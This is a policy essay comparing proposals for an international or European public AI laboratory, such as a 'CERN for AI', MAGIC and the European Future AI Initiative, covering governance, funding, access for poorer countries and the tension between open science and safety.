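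The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the laboratory rent spare computing capacity to private companies. It also hopes that chipmakers and drug companies that need secure computers will invest at the start. Renting out idle chips is sensible, but managers short of money might start to classify computing time that is useful for research as spare.

The EU's planned gigafactories would go further towards selling computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the official tender, which calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The European AI Forum, an industry group, has asked the European Commission to make the sites serve mainly European start-ups, smaller companies and research institutions. Unless the rules require this, universities would need public money to outbid commercial customers such as banks.

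MAGIC would control access by selecting people instead of allocating computing time. Hausenloy and colleagues propose choosing its scientists based on expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with as wide a mix of nationalities as possible. In a footnote, they add that some versions of MAGIC could include a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that people could use remotely while MAGIC monitored their work. The bank would help universities that the compute cap had stopped from training large models on their own machines, and would let MAGIC monitor much of the world's remaining AI research.

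### Votes, money and speed

CERN gives each member state one vote, which protects small members. In an AI laboratory, the same rule could let a group of countries that paid 10 per cent of the bill outvote those that paid the rest, and large contributors would be paying far more than they pay CERN. Requiring unanimity would prevent this by giving every member a veto. That might be wise if it let a member delay the release of a dangerous model, but not if it let one block a security repair.

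The usual compromise is to give each state some basic votes and add more according to its financial contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. The Centre for Future Generations prefers this approach but does not set the numbers, which determine who can block a decision. Suppose ten countries divide half the votes equally and half by contribution, and a major decision needs two thirds. A country that pays 40 per cent of the budget would have 25 per cent of the votes, and one that pays 20 per cent would have 15 per cent. Together they would have 40 per cent, enough to block any major decision.

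The think tank would further protect founding members. Expanding the membership and making other strategic changes could require a supermajority of the founders as well as of all members. This would stop newcomers from changing the laboratory's purpose, but it would also let the founders block strategic changes long after newer members had begun paying for much of the laboratory.

Belfield considers consensus, simple majorities and weighted votes, and doubts that the United States would accept any of them, because each could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. The allies would have to rely on complaining or leaving, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". An ally that left would give up the American data centres it had helped pay for, so its threat to leave would become less credible the more it paid.

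The Centre for Future Generations would model the laboratory's management on the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets the strategy and a director general manages the work. The laboratory's board would appoint the executive director and receive quarterly reports. The director would choose the other managers but would need the board's permission to add layers of hierarchy. The aim is to stop governments from steering research grants towards their own industries. The multinational memo proposes much the same balance between governments and management but does not specify how to achieve it.

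This division would make the laboratory faster, but a director could start and finish a large training run between two quarterly reports. The board could avoid this by listing in advance the few decisions that need its approval, such as starting the largest runs, and leaving the rest to the director. Stopping a run should be easier than starting one, so a security director could have the power to stop one alone.

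The think tank would fill the board with political representatives instead of scientists or executives, perhaps with a European Commission official to break ties. It reasons that AI is already political, and that a board which looked neutral would only invite hidden influence. This is persuasive, although it leaves the politicians with no formal outside oversight. Companies could advise but not vote. The plan reserves no seats for the public. Members of the Mission Alignment Board, which is supposed to keep the laboratory to its purpose, would propose their own successors. The governments would have to approve them, but over time the board could still fill with like-minded experts. Seats for hospital staff, consumer groups or citizens chosen by lot would bring in people who had not spent their careers in AI, and would slow decisions very little if they were on the advisory board.

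### How a host or a funder could take control

Voting rules do not fully protect a laboratory from its host country. The host controls the police, the electricity supply and the export laws, and the American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can restrict a model on its territory. Allies have also lost their share of a joint project before. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

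The Centre for Future Generations suggests that countries hosting a computing site or the central research hub might contribute more, for example by paying for their own infrastructure. If votes depended on contributions, a host country would then gain political control as well as physical control. To limit this, the founders could count only part of this spending towards votes, or cap any one country's share of the votes.

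Forethought worries most about capture by a leading country that becomes a dictatorship. Yet its Intelsat-style project would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any decision by simple majority. Its main protection is therefore to divide control of the chips and the weights among several members, rather than to rely on the voting rules. That seems right, because a government that was turning into a dictatorship would not feel bound by a vote. A copy of the weights in another country would be harder to ignore, though it would make the weights somewhat less secure.

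A company can gain influence without votes if the laboratory depends on its money. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, firms could pay for individual programmes and receive part of the intellectual property. A drug company might get the medical programme it wanted, while nobody paid for research on a disease that mainly affects poor people. The European laboratory launched in December 2026 will face this risk too. It has €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Publishing the contracts and limiting any one company's share would help. A large unconditional public budget would help more, because managers could then afford to refuse an offer.

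### Free use, licences and dividends

LAION and the public AI movement prefer free public use, which removes the need to calculate each country's share and lets a small company start work without a lawyer. But countries that paid nothing would benefit just as much, so each government has a reason to wait for another to build the laboratory.

Licences for members reduce that temptation. The 2025 memo promises their companies "guaranteed, cheap access" to the joint models, and compares this to public utilities and transport networks, which private firms use without building their own. Licensing rights that grew with each country's contribution would not fit this comparison well, because public utilities do not usually provide better service to customers in richer towns.

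In Belfield's partnership, an ally's rank would probably matter even more. The F-35 programme has three tiers of partners, and a partner's tier affects what technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how soon it gets aircraft. Belfield expects the United States to have the greatest access to the AI models and gain the most from them.

Reddel and Pataki propose dividends in addition to licences. Participants would hold shares in the laboratory, receive part of the income from its commercial models, and have access to its research and datasets. The laboratory could also reinvest the money or use it to reduce taxes. The law would allow dividends, since a Joint Undertaking may distribute profits to its members if its governing board agrees.

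It is much less certain that the laboratory would make any profits. Replacing the planned chips and networking equipment every four years would cost €4.5 billion a year, before salaries, electricity or new buildings. Its models would also have to compete with those of companies that already have hundreds of millions of customers. Governments should probably not count on dividends, and should judge the project by its research and its effect on the wider economy.

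MAGIC promises equal benefits to every signatory. Scientific discoveries are fairly easy to share equally, because telling one more country about a new medicine costs almost nothing. Income from general-purpose AI is harder to divide, and Hausenloy and colleagues offer no formula for it. An equal sum for each state would give Luxembourg as much as India, while an equal sum for each person would send most of the money to a few populous countries. States would probably insist on settling this before they gave up their own AI programmes.

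### What poorer countries would get

An open model would be the first of the laboratory's benefits to reach poorer countries, since their universities and companies could download it on the day of its release. They would still need chips to run it, as well as the skills and infrastructure that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* found lacking. A free hosted service such as the Public AI Inference Utility would reduce their need for their own chips, as long as it kept receiving donated ones.

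The Frontier AI Collaborative is the only plan designed mainly for these countries. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, negotiate fair prices and work with local businesses and charities to learn what people need. It could also arrange deeper access than companies usually sell, so developers could adapt a model instead of only sending it questions. One of its precedents is the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reserve for countries whose normal supply fails. A similar reserve of AI services would be valuable to a country cut off by an export order. The plan does much less to give the countries it serves control, because it guarantees them no vote.

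MAGIC promises poorer countries the most. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a developing state cannot restrain a global technology company by itself and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. As a member of MAGIC, it would have some influence over development and a share of the benefits. Most of these countries could not build frontier models, so they would give up little by joining, at least for now. The precedent Hausenloy and colleagues cite, the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, is less encouraging. They credit it with helping developing countries obtain medicines, but it also required many of those countries to introduce drug patents, and the countries had to fight for exceptions.

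The European plans offer less to poorer countries. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, even partial members would have to pay, and they might also have to meet standards of democracy and human rights. Universities and businesses from other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. Under the multinational memo, a poorer country might become a research partner and would benefit if the project forced American companies to lower their prices, but it would have no claim on the models.

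Belfield mentions the Global South only in a footnote, but that footnote makes a better case than many longer treatments. Everyone bears some of the risk of AI, so everyone has a moral claim to some of the benefits. Belfield observes, however, that many international agreements are deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries provide genetic resources such as plants and microbes in exchange for a share of the benefits. Poorer countries might similarly bargain with the data that developers use to train models, or with their help in preventing misuse of AI on their territory. But developers have already collected much of that data without asking, which reduces its bargaining value.

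### Three requests

Suppose Kenya is not a member of the laboratory and a Kenyan university wants the weights of a new model. Under LAION's plan, the university could download them. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, it could do the same if the model were low-risk. For a riskier model, the laboratory would offer the weights to qualified firms that help fund its programmes, which is little use to a university. The university's researchers might be able to join a programme or pay to send the model questions.

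If the memo's founding members had chosen licensing, they would probably refuse to send the weights, since their own companies would be paying for privileged access. Belfield's partnership would send weights only to licensed bodies in participating countries and would monitor them to prevent copying, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear fuel. MAGIC would refuse the researchers, and it would refuse a university in a member state too. The Collaborative, the most accommodating of the closed plans, would restrict the movement of weights but could give the researchers enough remote access to adapt the model to Swahili.

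Suppose a start-up in Estonia, a member state, wants to sell software that writes up doctors' notes. LAION would let the start-up and all its competitors worldwide build on the model for free. The Centre for Future Generations would do the same if the model were low-risk. If the model required a licence, the start-up might be unable to afford the contribution and have to buy access from a larger firm. The Centre would also let the laboratory turn away a company from a full member state if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government.

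The memo looks better for the start-up, because cheap access for domestic companies is one of its main promises. But a German competitor might get better terms if licensing rights depended on national contributions. In Belfield's partnership, the start-up could use a central service or buy from a licensed company in its own country. That company might also sell medical software, so the licence would have to stop it from favouring its own products. MAGIC would not supply a general-purpose model until it considered one safe, perhaps many years later. In the meantime, the start-up could build its own narrow medical system within the compute cap.

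A member's defence ministry might want to use the laboratory's model to plan cyberattacks. CERN's treaty rules out work for military requirements, but most of the AI proposals have no such ban. Under LAION's proposal, the ministry could get the open model whatever its licence said. The Centre for Future Generations' proposal includes European security among its goals and defensive cyber tools among its possible programmes. It recognises that such tools could also be used for attacks, so the laboratory's board would probably have to vote on the ministry's request.

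The ministry would probably be more welcome in the memo's partnership. The signatories want to strengthen their members' armed forces, and they say defence planning should not rely on models whose owners can withdraw permission. But if one member used the model in a war that the others opposed, the others would have to either accept it or withdraw the permission that the partnership was meant to guarantee. In Belfield's partnership, the American armed forces would get priority and the allies would get limited access, as with the F-35.

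The Collaborative could refuse military uses, since its membership rules might limit them. MAGIC's secrecy and focus on safety suggest that it would refuse too, but Hausenloy and colleagues include no rule on military use. A powerful member could argue that its soldiers needed the model to enforce the ban on everyone else. A laboratory that allowed only some military uses would have to run the model on its own servers, because it could not see what a ministry did with a copy on a classified network. Many ministries would reject this because the laboratory's staff could see their plans.

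## What European governments have set up under the name

None of the proposed large joint laboratories exists. European governments have started three smaller projects that draw on these proposals: subsidised computing centres, a programme for AI in science and, since December 2026, a non-profit laboratory.

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised in her political guidelines to set up a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The promise was ambiguous because the EU already has a European Research Council, which gives grants to scientists at their own institutions, whereas CERN builds and runs machines. The later dispute over the name is partly about which model she meant.

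### Seven gigafactories

The Commission started with computing hardware. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission Launches InvestAI Initiative, Urges Open-Source Approach*, the EU would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that a coalition of companies had promised. Part of the money would build four AI gigafactories. European Interest's *EU’s InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI* reported that each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the number in the existing AI factories, and that companies of every size would have access. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* reported that the gigafactories would receive €20 billion, partly from existing EU research and digital programmes and partly from member states' cohesion funds,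 which normally support poorer regions.

The plan had grown to seven sites by the time the call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* puts the available subsidy at just under €10 billion. The bidders it names include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl.

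That is about €1.4 billion of subsidy per site. At the prices in the Centre for Future Generations' budget, 100,000 accelerators with their buildings and networking would cost about €6.1 billion. If the sites are still that large, private investors would have to provide more than three quarters of the money, and they would expect to earn it back from customers. This probably explains why the tender specifies an industrial, market-driven model. Unlike a physicist applying for time at CERN, a university that wants time at a gigafactory may need a large budget as well as a good proposal.

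The gigafactory plan has stalled, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories of the 2025 multinational memo had counted on five gigafactories by 2027, which now looks optimistic. At the Dublin summit, in November 2026, EU leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that people could lose control of AI.

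### The Commission's case for the name

Hoos and Irgens of CAIRNE accuse the Commission of diluting the idea of a CERN for AI. Von der Leyen had acknowledged part of the objection in her Paris speech. She praised CERN for making many breakthroughs possible, including the World Wide Web, but added, "Of course there are differences." According to MediaPost, she said the AI gigafactories needed more capital and a private sector that was "fully involved". The Decoder summarised them as public-private partnerships on a model similar to CERN.

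Her point about capital is fair, because seven sites at €6.1 billion each would cost about €43 billion, and few finance ministers would agree to pay that without help. The Commission can also point out that its scientific advisers used the phrase for a distributed institute, so CAIRNE has no exclusive claim to it.

The need for private money explains why the gigafactories differ from CERN. CERN's members choose a research programme together and publish the results, while a gigafactory's customers would choose their own projects and could keep the results to themselves. A gigafactory is closer to a supplier that a CERN for AI might use.

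### RAISE, a programme for scientists

RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to the research council that von der Leyen promised. In its October 2025 strategy for AI in science, the Commission described RAISE as a virtual institute that would bring together computing power, data, talent and research funding. The strategy set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe to give scientists more computing power, and €58 million for research and doctoral networks under a RAISE pilot.

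This resembles EDIRAS, the distributed institute that the Commission's scientific advisers recommended in 2024. It also resembles the institute Hoos feared, one the Commission could assemble largely from its existing programmes. His fear was only partly justified, since €600 million is a substantial sum for university researchers who need a few hundred chips for a few weeks, though it would pay for about a tenth of a gigafactory.

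Retail-News' *Nvidia, Google DeepMind und Mistral unterstützen europäische KI-Forschung* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral among the organisations that offered in October 2026 to support European researchers with computing power and other AI resources. The offer is useful to researchers, such as biologists modelling proteins, but it is a weaker basis for independence because Nvidia is American and DeepMind belongs to an American company. Scientists who build their methods around donated tools may find it hard to switch when the donation ends.

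RAISE could still do useful work that a single laboratory would neglect. A hydrologist in Portugal or a linguist in Estonia needs data, modest computing time and help using them, and has little use for a frontier training run.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The laboratory originated at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025. *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* (Blankertz, 2025) reports that the two governments announced plans there for public-private development of frontier AI in Europe. They called the project the European Frontier AI Initiative and intended to launch it with the Commission in the first quarter of 2026.

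That date passed without a launch. The 54, a coalition of scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, also urged European leaders to reserve substantial funds for AI in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, lighten the rules and keep companies in Europe, according to Paperjam's *Buck et Tluszcz réclament plus d’ambition européenne dans l’IA*.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. EFAI appears to be the Berlin project under a new name, since it has the same main backers and the same non-profit, public-private structure. At the summit, eight companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, presented a separate set of industrial projects, but they had not yet settled how to pay for them. One is a privately funded centre that would design chips for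 robots, cars, aircraft and defence, with the first designs due by 2028, according to Kitson (2026), in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*.

The Élysée, the French president's office, says EFAI is meant for research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs more computing power and engineering than a university can supply. Filling that gap is a sensible role for a public laboratory and avoids competing directly with companies over chatbots. The founders also want to keep leading researchers in Europe and produce start-ups.

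They intend to look "beyond large language models". MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists four early priorities of the Frontier AI Initiative:

- Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that succeed.
- Agentic AI carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision.
- Physical AI controls robots and other machines.
- World models learn to predict how their surroundings will change, for instance what happens when a robot pushes a cup.

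Some of this agenda seems to have survived the name change. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, also gives models of the physical world as an example of EFAI's work. Large companies already invest heavily in all four fields, so the laboratory would have to choose its problems carefully to work on anything those companies are neglecting.

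### Who pays, and who would decide

EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, also for five years.

On these figures, companies supply up to four fifths of the initial money, but the public share is larger than the cash suggests if the states deliver the promised computing time. At the $1.50 an hour that *Airbus for AI* budgets, 500 million GPU hours would be worth $750 million, nearly as much as the private pledge. At commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour, they would be worth $3 billion to $5 billion. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the states have not yet decided how much each will contribute.

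Both named companies have interests of their own. AMD competes with Nvidia and would benefit if European researchers wrote software for its chips. This could make the laboratory less dependent on Nvidia but would tie it more closely to another American supplier. Schwarz Digits is bidding for a gigafactory and could later sell computing time to a laboratory it helps fund. These interests don't disqualify either company as a partner, but they are reasons to keep company representatives out of purchasing decisions.

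The states' main protection is the planned legal form, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC. The EU created this form in 2022 so that three or more member states could run a digital project together without negotiating a treaty. An assembly of members takes the main decisions and appoints a director. Companies may join, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much other members pay. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by certain EU programmes.

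These rules should stop AMD or Schwarz Digits from outvoting the governments. They would do little to stop a company from threatening to withhold next year's payment, and they would not cover money paid to a foundation outside the consortium.

The EDIC does not exist yet. The Commission has promised to speed up its approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Until the members adopt statutes and research rules, outsiders cannot know how votes will be divided among the states, where the scientists will work, or who will own a successful start-up. The promise of open science does not settle whether model weights will be released.

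Responding to the Berlin plan, Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, thinks that a European attempt to catch up at the frontier would strengthen the large American companies, which influence what AI researchers work on and would sell much of the equipment. She suspects that most citizens would get more immediate use from a Franco-German text-editing tool also shown in Berlin. Her criticism applies more to a laboratory that copies the leading companies than to one that works on neglected methods, so its relevance depends on which kind EFAI becomes.

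The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, welcomed the plan. Its *Frontier AI initiative* gives each European project a separate job: gigafactories supply computing power, RAISE coordinates existing researchers, and the new laboratory does work that is best kept in-house. CFG also praises handing successful projects to private investors when the investors are ready to take them over. That would free public money for new research, but taxpayers could lose control of the results just as they became valuable.

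The German government is also funding a different approach through its innovation agency, SPRIND, which has put €125 million into a contest to build frontier laboratories. Up to ten teams receive money for 24 months, and the OECD reports that up to three winners should then be able to raise €1 billion each. One government pays and the winners would be separate ventures, so this is not a CERN for AI. It does avoid depending entirely on one management's judgement, which is a real danger for EFAI.

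### How large it would be

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The table compares this with other European machines and proposals, assuming every chip runs all year.

| Project | Accelerators | GPU hours a year | Compared with EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | 11,400 | 100 million | 1 |
| The EU's 15 AI factories, by Ferrari's figure | 25,000 | 219 million | 2.2 times |
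| LAION's facility, or one gigafactory as planned in 2025 | 100,000 | 876 million | 9 times |
| CFG's laboratory | 400,000 | 3.5 billion | 35 times |

The last row counts both accelerators in each of CFG's superchips. Even if each superchip counted as one, the laboratory would be more than 17 times the size of EFAI.

A GPU hour is also a poor unit for comparing machines of different ages. Nvidia's B200, the type of accelerator in CFG's superchips, can do about seven times as many operations a second as the 2020 A100 in a number format common in training. EFAI will be much weaker than the table suggests if the founders supply hours on old machines, but it could match a cluster of many more old chips if they supply hours on new ones.

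The allocation is generous by the standards of public research, enough for ten projects the size of Switzerland's Apertus every year. At the Apertus team's efficiency, a full year's hours would provide about 10²⁶ operations, five times the compute used to train GPT-4. But using them all for a single training run would leave nothing for experiments, and the chips would have to be in one place, whereas several countries are to supply EFAI's hours.

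By Ferrari's figure, EFAI's share would be nearly half of the computing hours the AI factories could provide. Unless governments install new machines, those hours would have to come from the scientists and start-ups who use the factories now. The founders could avoid this by buying time at a gigafactory, if one opens soon enough.

The gap in money is wider than the gap in chips. If EFAI's first €1 billion has to last five years, it comes to €200 million a year, about a fiftieth of what the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) asked for. Spending all of it on salaries, at the average in CFG's budget, would employ 400 people, compared with the 3,000 CFG wanted.

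A fixed budget also covers less of the cost of a leading model each year. The 2025 memo projected that the cost of a leading training run would grow 2.4 times a year, while CFG puts the annual growth in the cost of developing frontier models at 3.5 times. At those rates, a leading model would cost between 33 and 150 times as much after four years, while EFAI's pledges would be the same size. These trends may slow, but EFAI cannot follow the leading companies for five years on its present resources unless its researchers find a much cheaper method.

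A laboratory of this size can still be worth having. Four hundred well-paid people with 11,400 GPUs would be an outstanding research group, and researchers often demonstrate new methods on small models first. The founders would disappoint people only if they kept describing the laboratory as Europe's way to reach the AI frontier.

### Measured against CAIRNE's six attributes

EFAI had not yet launched when Hoos and Irgens judged the Commission's initiatives in early 2026. The three projects compare as follows on the six attributes that CAIRNE takes from CERN.

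| Attribute | Gigafactories | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International treaty | No | No | No, an EDIC under EU law |
| Secure long-term funding | Partly, for construction | No, it depends on the EU budget | Partly, for five years |
| Independence and purely public money | No | No, the Commission leads and companies help | No, companies pay much of the cost |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each country | No | No | Undecided |
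| A single site | No, seven | No, a network | Undecided |
| Circulation of talent | No | Partly, through research networks | Undecided |

The gigafactories score lowest on CAIRNE's test, as expected of computing centres that will sell time to customers. RAISE is close to what CAIRNE's opponents wanted in the debate over a single site, so its low score reflects the test as much as the programme.

EFAI comes closest to CAIRNE's idea, because several states would own a laboratory together. EFAI cannot meet the condition on public money without replacing its private partners. The undecided attributes could be added without a treaty or another billion euros. The members could use the statutes to give each country one seat for a scientist and one for its government, put the research team in one city while leaving the computers where they are, and reserve a third of the posts for visitors from universities.

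An EDIC, like CFG's Joint Undertaking, lets the founders start sooner but offers less protection than a treaty. They could begin with the EDIC and negotiate a treaty while the laboratory is running, before the five-year private pledges run out.

### Measured against what safety advocates ask for

The next table lists the main demands of people who want a joint laboratory to prevent severe harm. MAGIC's supporters add the last demand, a ban.

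| Demand | Gigafactories | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI | Only if customers choose it | Possible, but science in general comes first | Undecided |
| Strong security for weights | Up to operators and customers | Not its main concern | Undecided |
| Power to stop a run or withhold a model | Left to developers and regulators | Left to developers and regulators | Undecided |
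| A ban on dangerous development elsewhere | No | No | No |

The gigafactories could make matters worse from this point of view, because they would increase the number of places able to train a powerful model, and their operators would earn money by keeping the chips busy. They would also make it easier for governments to impose controls. Each subsidy contract could require operators to know who is running the largest jobs and to stop a job on a regulator's order.

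The earlier plan for EFAI gives safety advocates some hope. The original announcement set a goal of building models that were "more reliable" as well as more capable. CFG wanted the founders to turn this into a mission centred on interpretability, technical robustness and human agency, meaning that people understand a system and can control it. It also called for adequate security, because valuable research attracts spies. The priorities that MLex lists are less reassuring because they include reinforcement learning and agentic AI, which are ways to make systems act more independently. That independence is much of what worried Miotti and Wasil. Safety researchers can use the same methods, since nobody can learn to control agents without building some, but the laboratory would need to reserve money for that work.

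CFG's advice also conflicts with EFAI's promise of open science. CFG saw the laboratory as the right place for security-sensitive research and for "dual-use" work, which can serve both civilian and military purposes. EFAI's statutes could reconcile the two by making publication the default and letting an independent board withhold dangerous results. If the founders do not settle this before a dangerous result appears, the private partners will want a product, the defence ministries will want secrecy, and the scientists will invoke the promise of open science they were hired under.

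The safety rules in the EU's AI Act will apply to EFAI whatever its founders decide. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Before and after such a model reaches the market, its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. If EFAI trained as efficiently as the Apertus team, it could exceed that threshold with a tenth of its yearly GPU hours, or about five weeks on all its GPUs. The Commission's AI Office can demand access to such models to evaluate them, whereas the proposed AI Safety Project would have had to negotiate access with each company.

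The Act is much narrower than safety advocates want. It largely exempts research before a model's release, so it would do little about a system that became dangerous during training or that a thief copied from the laboratory. Pressure in Europe is also towards weaker rules. Blankertz reports that "First innovate, then regulate" was the constant refrain in Berlin, and The 54 want lighter regulation along with more money. A founding government that cares about severe harm would do better to put its conditions into EFAI's statutes in 2027, while the laboratory still needs that government's signature and computers.

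## Whether one institution could serve both purposes

Holger Hoos, who campaigns for a European research centre, and Yoshua Bengio, who worries about severe harm from AI, both signed the 2025 memo for a multinational laboratory. Their agreement is only mild evidence that one institution could satisfy both camps, because the memo leaves the hardest decisions, such as when to stop a training run, to whoever founds the laboratory.

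### The case for building one laboratory

The argument for a joint institution rests on three premises:

- Supporters of public AI and people worried about severe harm both distrust control of AI by a few companies.
- Both need public compute, and researchers who would otherwise work for those companies.
- Safety research is a public good, so both would help to pay for it.

Governments are unlikely to fund two very large laboratories. If all three premises hold, it seems sensible to build one and share it.

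Both groups distrust the companies developing AI. Schuhmann and colleagues don't want public institutions to depend on the "benevolence" of companies that pursue short-term profit, and Hausenloy and colleagues object to a small group of companies developing AI quickly and in secret. But the two groups want different remedies. If a public laboratory published a model as good as the best commercial one, LAION would consider this a success because one more institution would have the technology, while MAGIC's supporters would see it as another source of danger.

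The two purposes overlap more usefully in compute and talent. Chatham House reports hopes that a public centre would give academics and students an alternative to working for large technology companies. It could also bring in researchers from countries with little computing power. Much safety research needs only moderate computing power and older models, so safety researchers and university scientists could share machines for most of the year. They would conflict mainly when someone wanted most of the chips for one frontier model.

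The public-good premise is the best supported of the three, since companies produce too few of the tests and auditing tools that their competitors can use for free. Chatham House also wants a definition of AI safety that covers the full range of harms, informed by discussions among a representative sample of humanity. Public-interest groups would have good reason to fund research on those terms. But the premise is a better argument for a joint research fund, which could pay universities and existing safety institutes, than for governments training a frontier model together, which it gives them little reason to do.

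### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The two camps can accept the same rule for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this idea to an earlier split between researchers concerned with present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with much more powerful future systems. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a practice and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. Stix and Maas recommend this when people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments supported despite very different beliefs about where those rights come from.

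One parallel to a joint laboratory is the debate over publishing AI research that people could misuse. Some scientists want precautions before publication because criminals might use the research to exploit vulnerable people. Others fear what would happen if developers eventually built very advanced AI in the open. Both groups could support the same precautions.

A joint laboratory could adopt several rules that both camps would support. If its statutes required outside experts to test every large model before release, public AI supporters would want the tests because taxpayers deserve to know what they paid for, and safety advocates would want them because a model might help someone make a weapon. Both camps would also favor protection for whistleblowers and a public record of who approved each release.

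Stix and Maas acknowledge that the parties to such an agreement may not know which future case will break it, because they avoid discussing their disagreement. For a joint laboratory, the most likely case is a model that testers find moderately dangerous. Public AI supporters might think the benefits of publishing it outweigh the risk, while safety advocates would want to keep it closed. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that an early compromise can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

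Another danger is that the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development". The joint proposals already have this problem with "trustworthy AI", which can mean an accurate product or one that people can reliably control. Stix and Maas advise tying an agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

Stix and Maas also give historical evidence that agreement on specifics helps. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, Stix and Maas suggest, lost a chance to influence policy. These cases are more encouraging for a common rule than for a common laboratory. The missile treaty set limits that its supporters could write down in advance,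 and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A laboratory has to make new decisions every week about staff, chips and publications, and its founders cannot foresee most of them.

### The case against building one laboratory

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- An exclusive mandate would shut out the many independent developers that public AI needs.
- A laboratory built for independence must keep up with the frontier.
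- A laboratory that must keep up cannot easily stop when its work becomes dangerous.

The objection to an exclusive mandate is decisive against MAGIC but doesn't apply to the other proposals. Hausenloy and colleagues offer a small network of official laboratories as a fallback, but this would leave everyone outside the network under the same ban. But a laboratory without an exclusive mandate offers much less to the people who wanted MAGIC, because it can stop only its own work.

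People who want independence disagree about whether the laboratory has to keep up with the frontier. Experts whose findings the European Commission published called models behind the frontier "an imperfect substitute" for frontier models. The signatories of the 2025 memo go further, saying that only models competitive with the frontier would make their countries less vulnerable, though they add that the partnership need not lead the field.

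In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, a policy brief for the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, Martens (2024) argues instead that Europe could raise productivity a good deal with AI applications below the frontier, which need far less computing power and investment. That is probably right for most businesses, but it doesn't help a government that fears losing access to the best models for research or defence.

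*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, takes a position between these. It treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial but focuses on securing access to foreign models, because a successful European frontier project would cost so much. A country that followed this advice could still build a public laboratory, mainly as insurance against losing that access.

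How long the laboratory could pause depends on how far behind the frontier governments would let it fall. Suppose they want its best model to stay within 12 months of the frontier, and that model is now six months behind. The laboratory could pause for about six months before failing at its task. If they want it to match the leading companies, it could not pause at all without failing.

Stopping would also be expensive for a laboratory that hoped to catch up later. By CFG's estimate of frontier cost growth, matching the leader would become almost twice as expensive during a six-month pause. Leaving the €13 billion of chips in CFG's plan idle for those six months, an eighth of their working life, would also waste about €1.6 billion. The laboratory could avoid most of that waste by using the chips for safety research or for running older models. The premise is therefore too strong as a general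 claim about public laboratories, but it is a good reason not to promise both to match the leading companies and to be ready to stop.

### The racing objection

Safety advocates also worry that even a careful public laboratory could make other developers less careful. Companies tend to shorten their testing when they think a competitor is close behind, and a laboratory with billions in public money would be another competitor. If it published its methods, it would also help everyone else go faster.

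How much this objection matters depends on the laboratory's size. Based on figures available in 2026, EFAI will have about a hundredth as many GPUs as Meta or OpenAI, and neither company is likely to change a release date because of it. The much larger laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations might well lead them to do so. A small laboratory avoids this problem but has little power to improve the companies' behaviour by competing with them.

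Supporters reply that a public laboratory could slow down because it has no shareholders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says in a note that the partnership would have no obligation to pursue short-term profit or market share, and could use its resources more strategically to develop safe AI. CFG similarly argues that a non-profit structure would shield researchers at the project that became EFAI from the pressure to "release or perish".

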